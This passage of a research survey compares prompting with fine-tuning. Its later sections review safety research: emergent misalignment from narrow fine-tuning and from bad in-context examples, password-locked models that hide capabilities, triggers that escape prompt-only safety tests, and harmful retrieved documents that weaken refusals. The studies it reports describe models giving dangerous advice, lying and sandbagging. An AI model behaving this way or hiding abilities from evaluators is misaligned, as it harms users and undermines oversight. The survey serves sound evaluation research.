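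A gradient step on the same sentence has a narrower effect. It lowers the loss on the description, −log *p*(description | name), by making the description more likely after the name. This loss does not include the probability of the name given the description.

Training a model on "A B" can make B more likely after A without making A more likely after B. For example, a very small model might have four tokens, A, B, C and D, and a table with a score for every possible next token after each token. All scores start at 0, so every next token has a probability of 0.25. One gradient step on "A B" with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.75 to the score for B after A and subtracts 0.25 from the other scores in A's row, which raises the probability of B after A to 0.48. B's row does not change, so the probability of A after B stays at 0.25 however long the model trains on "A B".

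*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves a similar result for bilinear models, which score a pair of tokens using their vectors and a weight matrix. The matrix need not be symmetric, so a strong link from A to B implies nothing about the link from B to A. Starting from a model that can already reverse relations does not help with new facts. The paper extends this analysis to one-layer transformers. A deep network could in principle use the same internal features for both directions, but the celebrity experiment suggests that ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably produce them.

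### Training on inferences the model draws in context

Since the model can reverse a fact in its context, it can also write out the reversed fact as training data. Lampinen and colleagues used this to improve fine-tuning in two ways. In the local version, they prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence separately, so "trillips are taller than zax" also yields "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, they put the entire dataset in the context, added one document, and asked for everything that followed from combining them. They then fine-tuned on the original documents and these inferences.

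Adding these sentences to the training data raised fine-tuning to about the level of prompting on the celebrity reversals, and often above it on the hierarchy dataset. The sentences contained no outside information. They stated explicitly what the original documents had only implied, so the model could be trained on those statements directly.

So the weights could hold the reversed facts, but the usual training procedure had failed to put them there. This supports the view that a model learns differently from the same examples through prompting than through fine-tuning. It is much weaker evidence that one method can produce behavior the other cannot.

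*Latent learning* (2025) compares this difference with findings from psychology. Rats exploring a maze seem to learn things that are irrelevant to their current goal but useful later. The paper proposes that episodic memory, the recall of particular experiences, allows more flexible use of the past than gradual learning does. For a language model, the equivalent would be putting the original document back in the context when a question calls for it.

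### Similar accuracy with different errors

The reversal tests require a model to apply known facts in a new way. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that the methods also differ on an ordinary classification task on which they have similar accuracy.

Each input is a point on a grid, given as a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A straight line divides the grid, and the model has to label points on one side "Baz" and points on the other "Rud". The researchers varied the line's angle. They gave Llama-3-8B up to 200 examples of each label, in the same order, either in the prompt or as training data. They then tested the model on all 10,000 points to see where each method made mistakes and how often.

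#### The pull toward comparing numbers

With few examples, the prompted model tended to extend a label along rows and columns that contained a number from the prompt, and to place the boundary near the diagonal, where the label depends only on which number is larger. Its boundary was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60. Both tendencies were weaker but still present at 200 examples per label. The fine-tuned model also did better on lines at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, but its boundary shifted less toward the diagonal.

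Accuracy is a poor way to detect whether a model has learned the true boundary or is only comparing the two numbers. Suppose the true boundary is a line through the middle of the grid at 30 degrees. A model that only compared the numbers would use a 45-degree line instead. It would still be right on about 89% of points, because the two lines enclose only 11% of the grid, but it would be wrong on every point between them, such as (80, 70). Fine-tuning also made the model more confident than prompting did with the same number of examples, so the two gave different probabilities even where their labels agreed.

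#### Alternating labels

The prompted model failed when the examples alternated strictly between the two labels. The last example was a "Rud", and the model answered "Baz" to every query, even for points that the prompt had labeled "Rud". It continued the pattern of labels and ignored the line. This happened in all ten sets of examples that the team tried. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

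Shuffling the examples easily avoids this failure, so it is evidence only against the data claim, and only when the examples happen to be in a bad order. But it suggests that fitting a boundary is one of several ways a prompted model can continue a text. Confavreux and colleagues consider their results more consistent with inference from expectations learned in pretraining than with literal gradient descent.

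#### Representations inside the model

The team also compared the vectors the model computes for different inputs. In the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, these vectors collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, that pointed in opposite directions. The prompted model's vectors stayed varied throughout, so they still reflected which numbers were in the input. LoRA reduced the collapse but left the model much closer to full fine-tuning than to prompting. Freezing the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores did not prevent the collapse.

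Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the collapse may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize poorly, because the discarded information might matter for a new task. They acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. The prompted model's tendencies toward rows and columns and toward the diagonal also appeared in Qwen3-8B and in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. Several of these newer or larger models were less accurate than Llama-3-8B, so the tendencies are probably not just a sign of a weak model.

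### An older dispute over which method generalizes better

Earlier studies disagreed about which method generalizes better. Some comparisons had tested prompting in very large models, such as GPT-3, against fine-tuning in models hundreds of times smaller. To correct this, *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on the same seven OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave each method 16 examples.

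One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, catches models that only check for shared words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", though both use the same words. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 8 to 12 percentage points on average in the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. At 30 billion, the two methods were about equal.

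Yin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, reached the opposite conclusion with tasks that contain a hidden shortcut. In one of their arithmetic problems, (2+3)+(−1−4+5)×(10+6+2−8), the second bracket equals zero, so a model that spots this can skip the third. Other tasks involved predicting a program's output, judging whether two cities are connected, and evaluating logical expressions. They fine-tuned on 1,600 examples and compared the result with prompts of up to 32. The table gives accuracy in percent for their three largest models:

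| Task | Yi-6B, fine-tuned | Yi-6B, prompted | Qwen1.5-7B, fine-tuned | Qwen1.5-7B, prompted | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 88.2 | 48.2 | 89.3 | 67.9 | 75.2 | 76.3 |
| Code | 78.7 | 80.9 | 72.0 | 86.8 | 72.0 | 82.8 |
| Connections | 52.5 | 98.0 | 78.8 | 98.0 | 72.5 | 90.9 |
| Logic | 64.1 | 68.3 | 41.7 | 79.8 | 54.5 | 74.3 |

Yin and colleagues found that prompting outperformed fine-tuning on code, connections and logic in all seven models they tested. Fine-tuning did better on arithmetic in four of the models, by 21 to 40 points. They describe this advantage as slight and limited to Qwen models, but their figures show large leads, including one for Yi-6B, which is not a Qwen model.

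One model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, was also tested on problems outside the range of the examples. Its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 89.9% to 32.1% with fine-tuning and from 63.4% to 34.5% with prompting. On the true-or-false logic problems, the fine-tuned model scored 0.1%. Guessing would get about half right, so the model was probably giving answers in the wrong form.

Differences in training explain much of the disagreement. Mosbach and colleagues made 40 passes through their data, whereas Yin and colleagues made one. Yin and colleagues report that accuracy stopped improving partway through, but their learning rate was falling, so this does not show what more passes would have achieved. Results also depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, researchers evaluate. Mosbach and colleagues found that many more fine-tuned models generalized well when checkpoints were chosen by out-of-distribution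 accuracy, and about 50 test examples were enough to make that choice. Prompting had no comparable advantage.

The two studies also used different models and tasks. When prompted, most OPT models did little better on HANS than they would have by always giving the most common answer, so fine-tuning was compared with a weak baseline. Yin and colleagues tested several newer models on problems in which each example shows the same shortcut, which may suit prompting. Neither study supports a general ranking, and Ghosh and colleagues later found prompting and fine-tuning about equal on unfamiliar artificial languages.

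### Moving the effect of a context into a trained store

The converse question is whether training can take over what a context achieves. Context distillation is the most direct way to try. A teacher model answers with the context *c* in its input, and a student learns to give the same probabilities without it. Training minimizes

Σ KL(*p*_θ(· | *c*, *x*) ‖ *p*_θ′(· | *x*))

over many texts *x*, where θ′ are the student's weights. This loss measures how far the student is from reaching the prompted behavior. Unlike the formulas that convert a prompt into weights, it allows the trainer to use as many sample questions as needed.

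*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective to compress long documents. The student's weights stay frozen, and a small set of trainable keys and values, called a cartridge, replaces the document's keys and values. A cartridge is therefore a kind of soft prompt, and most of the paper's results concern prompts more than weights.

The first attempt trained the cartridge to predict the document's text. The cartridge memorized the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then answered other kinds of questions badly. As with the celebrities, training on the raw text stored the information in a form that the model could not easily use in other ways.

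The method that worked has the model quiz itself:

1. Take a piece of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and put it in the model's context.
2. Have the model write a question or request about it, using one of several general instructions, such as asking for a summary.
3. Have the model answer with the same piece in its context.
4. Train the cartridge so that the model gives the same probabilities without the piece.

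Averaged across benchmarks, cartridges performed as well as putting the full document in the context, while using 38.6 times less memory and letting a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving ranged from about 10 times for medical records to 100 times for research papers. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large collections of documents.

Training a cartridge also works on documents too long for the model's window. One test involves translating from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook of 484,000 tokens. Llama-8B's window holds only 128,000. On a measure of overlap with a correct translation, a cartridge trained on the whole book scored 11.0 points higher than a prompt containing the beginning of the book. It matched a prompt containing a 60,000-token version that people had edited to remove irrelevant material. However, training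 takes about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors for each document.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared cartridges with a method that changes weights, by training LoRA updates on the same synthetic conversations. At about 0.6 gigabytes, the cartridge beat LoRA by 4.5 points on Kalamang. As the LoRA update grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3%. Changing weights can evidently replace much of what a document does in the context, but in this experiment LoRA did so less efficiently than cartridges and with more damage to general knowledge. The team did not test full fine-tuning in this experiment.

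#### Questions that have nothing to do with the document

Cartridges can interfere with unrelated questions more than a drop of 0.4 points on MMLU suggests. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in which they loaded a cartridge, asked unrelated questions, and checked general knowledge, obedience to instructions and whether the document leaked into the answer. Cartridges disturbed the model more than the full document did. Some answers included invented quotations attributed to the document, even though it had no bearing on the question.

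When an ordinary document is in the context, attention can give it little weight if the question is about something else. The cartridge's training doesn't reward this, because every training question is about the document. Methods that keep some of the document's original keys and values caused less disturbance but preserved less of its content.

Laguna and colleagues offer two remedies. The first is to mix general questions into the training data, using the answers the model gives without any document as targets. Making even 1% of the data general questions helped substantially, and they settled on 5% because large amounts made the cartridge worse on its own document. The second is a router that compares each query with the ten most similar training questions and removes the cartridge if the match is poor. It made the right choice for over 90% of both related and unrelated queries.

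Whether a cartridge matches the behavior of the model with the document in context therefore depends on which queries the task includes. It may succeed if they are all about the document, but fail if they also include everything else a user might ask.

### How fine-tuning can weaken later in-context learning

Fine-tuning can also change how well a model later learns from prompts. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analyze this using linear attention and regression in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*. Their pretrained model predicts well when the prompt contains many examples, but can only answer 0 when it contains none. They then fine-tune the model to solve one task without examples.

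If training can change all the attention weights, one optimal solution stores the task's coefficients in the value matrix and makes the query attend equally to every position. For a task with the rule *y* = 2*x*, the model can output the average of 2*x* + *y* over all positions, with *y* set to 0 for the query. Given only the query 3, it correctly answers 6. If the prompt also contains the correct examples (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the three positions contribute 4, −4 and 6, which average to 2, so the model gets the answer wrong even though the examples come from the task it was trained on.

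Freezing the query and key matrices and training only the value matrix avoids most of this damage, because the model can still compare the query with the examples. The table applies the formulas of Lee and colleagues to inputs of five numbers, with an unavoidable error of 0.1 and a worst error of 1.1. The columns for many examples give the limit as their number grows, and the opposite task reverses the sign of every coefficient:

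| Training | No examples | Many examples | Many examples of the opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, with some prompts that contain examples | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Including examples in the fine-tuning prompts restores the model's performance on the target task but makes it slightly worse at learning the opposite one.

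A test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed the same tendencies. Full fine-tuning to answer MMLU's humanities questions without examples improved accuracy on that task but lowered accuracy when the prompt contained seven examples. Training only the value matrices improved accuracy without examples by a similar amount and preserved accuracy with them. Adding prompts with examples to the training further improved humanities accuracy but reduced seven-example accuracy on science and mathematics. The test used one small model that had probably already received instruction training, so the size of the effect in current models remains uncertain.

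## Instilling and undoing safety training by prompt and by fine-tuning

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, may respond to a question by repeating it, inventing others or answering in an unhelpful form. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on sample conversations and then, usually, on people's preferences between answers. This training also teaches it to decline harmful requests. If prompts can reach every fine-tuned behavior, some prompt should make a base model behave like a safe assistant, and another should make a safe assistant behave as badly as fine-tuning could make it behave.

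### An assistant made by prompt alone

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to turn base models into assistants with a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with friendly, well-organized answers. One example is a request for help hurting someone, which the assistant declines before suggesting better ways to handle the dispute. A longer version of the prompt has eight examples. Language models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, using 200 harmful requests to test safety and 800 ordinary ones to test the other five.

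| Model | Average of six qualities | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B, official fine-tuned version | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, three examples | 4.63 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7B, official fine-tuned version | 4.44 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B, no examples | 3.33 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B, three examples | 4.74 | 4.96 |
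| Llama-2-70B, official fine-tuned version | 4.67 | 5.00 |

These are large changes for such a short prompt, and in two of the three models the prompt scored higher overall than fine-tuning. But an average is a poor measure of safety, because rare failures barely affect it. Mistral-7B's average of 4.92 could come from 196 perfectly safe answers and four as harmful as the scale allows.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning had changed the models. They generated answers with a fine-tuned model, then checked which token the base model ranked highest at each position, given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7B, the base and fine-tuned versions had the same top token at 77.7% of positions, and the fine-tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2%. Many of the other tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank" and "However", or belonged to refusals and warnings.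 Lin and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning mostly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. This fits the view that prompts select among learned tasks.

The percentages understate the change because the base model always continued from text that the other model had written, as with the instruction to answer in French. If 7.8% of tokens fall outside the base model's top three predictions, a 200-token answer contains about 16 such tokens, and one of them may be the "cannot" that makes the answer a refusal.

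### Where more examples stop helping

The prompt looked weaker when Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried it on more models. They used MT-Bench, a benchmark that asks a question and then a follow-up, with GPT-4 grading each answer from 1 to 10. The table compares base models given the three-example prompt with the developers' own fine-tuned versions:

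| Model | First answer, prompted | First answer, fine-tuned | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting outperformed fine-tuning only on first answers from Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, the two models for which Lin and colleagues had also found it better. Some of its success came from the settings for choosing tokens. With Lin and colleagues' settings and no examples, a later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with the prompt.

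Zhao and colleagues then added examples from a high-quality dataset, up to about 50 in the later Mistral model and more than 200 in Llama-3.1-8B. First answers improved until the prompt held between 10 and 30 examples and then levelled off, and in Llama-3.1-8B they became slightly worse beyond 100. Choosing examples carefully helped more than adding them at random. The team tested 100 candidates and found one extra example that raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more raised it to 7.81, which closes about two-thirds of the gap to the official version, although using MT-Bench itself to pick the examples inflates the result.

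The researchers also fine-tuned both base models on the same examples. In the Mistral model, the two methods gave nearly identical first answers with up to 50 examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score.

The methods differed far more on follow-up questions. Every example in the dataset contained a single question and answer. Fine-tuning on these examples still improved follow-up answers, but adding them to the prompt eventually made follow-up answers worse than the base model's. The prompted model seems to copy the format of its examples too closely. Prompting with two-question examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding three more examples with labels to separate them raised it to 6.71, still a point below the official version's score.

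The data claim holds up fairly well for first answers in small datasets but fails for conversations. The pretrained-model claim remains open, since a search over 100 candidate examples covers very few of the possible prompts. Zhao and colleagues did not test safety, but their results on conversations are a reason for caution about the safety scores above, because people who want a harmful answer may keep asking after the first refusal.

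### Broad misconduct from narrow fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried to produce the same kind of misconduct by both prompting and fine-tuning, which allows a closer comparison. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that the users had not asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites praise for Nazis, lies in answer to factual questions and dangerous medical advice as examples.

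Training data other than insecure code also produce emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o and found a larger effect from wrong advice in other fields. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers to test questions over 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites studies that produced the effect with reinforcement learning, including one whose rewards involved no harmful content.

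One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens something the model learned in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples. These features responded to web documents about villains and domination. When the researchers strengthened single features in well-behaved models, up to 62% of answers became misaligned. A model can therefore behave this way without any change to its weights if someone alters its internal activations directly, but this doesn't show that a text prompt can alter them in the same way.

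*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, so its answers become erratic whatever role it plays. If that is right, a prompt that only calls up a villain would reproduce only part of the fine-tuned behavior.

### The same effect from examples in the context

Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that bad examples from a narrow domain can also cause broad misconduct when placed in a prompt, with no change to the weights. They explained the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to put the context first made the effect stronger. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested the effect in newer models and tried to find which part of the prompt causes it.

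Their prompts contained eight examples of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. They then asked 64 questions, mostly on other topics, and a judge model counted an answer as misaligned if it made sense but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. With ten sets of examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. Removing every question related to money, danger, health or crime hardly changed these rates. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, for instance, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home.

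When the same reckless answers appeared as excerpts from documents, the rates of misaligned answers fell below 1%. Explicitly asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate to 68.0% in one experiment on financial advice, while the same request with harmless documents produced no misaligned answers. Misalignment therefore required both harmful material and a cue to continue the behavior it showed.

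The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how the training data is presented. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with models fine-tuned on conversations in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. These models appeared well behaved in the original tests, unlike models fine-tuned on the same kind of code without that explanation.

The effect of in-context examples varied greatly between models. With financial advice, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 only 1.6%, close to its rate of 0.8% with documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but each was tested on only 32 answers per condition, and a model with a true rate of 5% would still give none in 32 answers about one time in five. A separate test of smaller Qwen and Mistral models found no consistent effect even with 128 examples.

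The financial advice affected Gemini most with two to eight examples, and the effect weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. This is a problem for the data claim, which implies that the model should behave more like its fine-tuned counterpart as the prompt includes more of the training set.

### Why similar rates need not mean similar conduct

The experiments on Gemini show that a model can become broadly misaligned without any change to its weights, but not that it then behaves as it would after fine-tuning. Gemini's rate of about 31% and OLMo's of over 40% come from different models, examples, questions and judges, so we can infer almost nothing about the two methods from the difference of about ten points. The zero rates are equally hard to interpret, because they come from one style of prompt and nobody fine-tuned the same models on the same eight examples.

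Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They made four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters misbehave in three ways: by fine-tuning on insecure code, by a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to act evil, and by eight examples of evil answers. They then gave the models 2,000 questions from real users, and GPT-5.4 rated how harmful the answers were from 0 to 100.

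They also measured how far each question was from the insecure-code training data. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the original model's internal vector for the question and the average vector for the training prompts. A negative correlation means questions more like the training data received more harmful answers.

| Method | Average harmfulness | Correlation of distance with harmfulness |
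|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.68 | −0.745 |
| System prompt to act evil | 49.94 | −0.082 |
| Eight examples of evil answers | 17.46 | +0.429 |

On average, the system prompt caused more misconduct than fine-tuning did, so prompting is not simply a weaker method. But the two methods caused misconduct on different questions, so a prompt that matched the fine-tuned model's average would not necessarily reproduce its behavior.

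Li and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. Their test is somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because the prompted models never saw the insecure code, so there was little reason to expect distance from that code to predict their answers. A better comparison would put the insecure code itself in the context, or measure distance from the eight examples. GPT-5.4's ratings also correlated only at about 0.6 with human ratings.

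The results for Qwen3.5 come closest to showing a disagreement between fine-tuning and prompting. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter version on insecure code, and it gave more harmful answers to questions close to the training data. Liu and colleagues found that eight examples of bad advice in the context had no effect. The two studies used different examples and possibly different versions of the model, so the disagreement is only weak evidence against the data claim. It is not evidence against the pretrained-model claim, because an explicit instruction may succeed where examples fail.

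To settle the matter, researchers would have to use the same bad examples to prompt one copy of a model and fine-tune another, then compare the answers question by question. The examples should also be in the same format for both methods. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, in the training data without changing the content, the misalignment from fine-tuning fell by 52.5% on average.

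### Weakened refusals and hidden capabilities

Liu and colleagues review research that found long prompts can weaken models' refusals of harmful requests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies that found small fine-tuning runs can also weaken them.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a model can do something but does not do it when asked. This matters to evaluators checking whether a model has a dangerous ability. To create cases where they knew the model had the ability, the researchers trained models, most with about seven billion parameters, to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tested whether fine-tuning without the password would restore the stronger performance.

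Fine-tuning usually recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also revealed abilities on other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognize a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the performance in many cases.

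The method was less successful when the demonstrations were often wrong or when the model could not imitate them well. On one task, explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers left a large gap. Greenblatt and colleagues expect the same difficulty with a model whose hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. Their models also hid abilities because of one particular kind of training, and abilities that a model hides for another reason might be harder to unlock.

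The password is itself a prompt that produces the hidden behavior, so these models are not counterexamples to the pretrained-model claim. But a prompt is of little use for safety testing if no evaluator can find it. An evaluator who knew only that the password had ten tokens would face the 10⁵⁰ possibilities counted earlier, whereas a gradient step on one demonstration can change the model's answers directly.

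### Safety tests that only use prompts

When an evaluator fails to get a dangerous answer by prompting, the result rules out only the prompts tried. If users can only send text, the remaining risk is that a determined user might find a prompt that works, given more time. If users can fine-tune the model or download its weights, the evaluator should also test fine-tuning, because training on a few examples may reveal abilities that no tested prompt did. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and note that this definition covers misuse through a text interface but not what people with fine-tuning access could easily obtain.

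Outside evaluators often cannot run the stronger test, which is fine-tuning. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, they would need special access or would have to rely on the company's own results. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model could already do, because it can teach new abilities. One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so success after one suggests that the model already had the ability. Success after a long training run is more ambiguous, so evaluators should report how much data they used.

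Prompt-only tests can also miss misconduct in a fine-tuned model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On ordinary test questions, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. The rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3% when the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code, which resembled the training data.

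The trigger can also be less obvious. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Further training on good examples did not reliably remove the problem. Models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation could pass the ordinary tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. A model's fine-tuned behavior includes its responses to all queries, and the ordinary tests sampled only queries where those responses looked harmless. Tests should therefore include some questions that resemble the training data. The developer can write these, but an outside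 evaluator who hasn't seen the data can only guess what to include.

### Assurances about fixed weights

A developer may promise that the model it runs has exactly the weights that evaluators tested, and an auditor can check this by comparing the files. This promise rules out later fine-tuning, but the prompt can still change the model's behavior. Adding eight examples to the context raised Gemini's rate of misaligned answers from less than 1% to about 31%, with no change to its weights.

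Few users would assemble such a prompt by accident, but software supplies much of a modern model's context, which can include search results, records of earlier conversations and the output of other programs. Liu and colleagues tested this with software that retrieved eight documents for each question from a collection in which half were harmful. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of answers on financial topics and 2.6% on sports were unsafe. These rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when the prompt presented the documents as behavior to continue. The effect on unrelated questions was much weaker.

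In some models, the effect of harmful answers in the context depended on their source. When asked to continue the earlier pattern, Gemini followed harmful answers whether they appeared as its own previous turns or as tool output. Grok followed them in 35.2% of cases on financial advice when they appeared as its own turns, but in only 1.0% when they appeared as tool output. The result of a safety test may therefore not hold when the same model sees the same text in a different arrangement.

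Prompts can also restore good conduct. In two kinds of attack on Gemini, between 40.0% and 56.2% of answers were misaligned. After Liu and colleagues added a system message that marked the harmful material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of the four tests was misaligned. This is newer and stronger evidence for safety by prompt than the scores of base models, but the model had already been through safety training. The researchers did not try attacks designed to get around the message, and zero out of 105 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

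An assurance about a model's conduct would thus have to specify the system prompt, the material that software may add to the context, and how the software labels that material, as well as the weights. Evaluators should test the model with long histories as well as single questions. A developer that changes the prompt, the added material or its labels would need to repeat the tests even if the weights stay the same. If good conduct depends on the system prompt, the developer also has to prevent users from removing it, which it can do on its own servers but not once it has released the weights.
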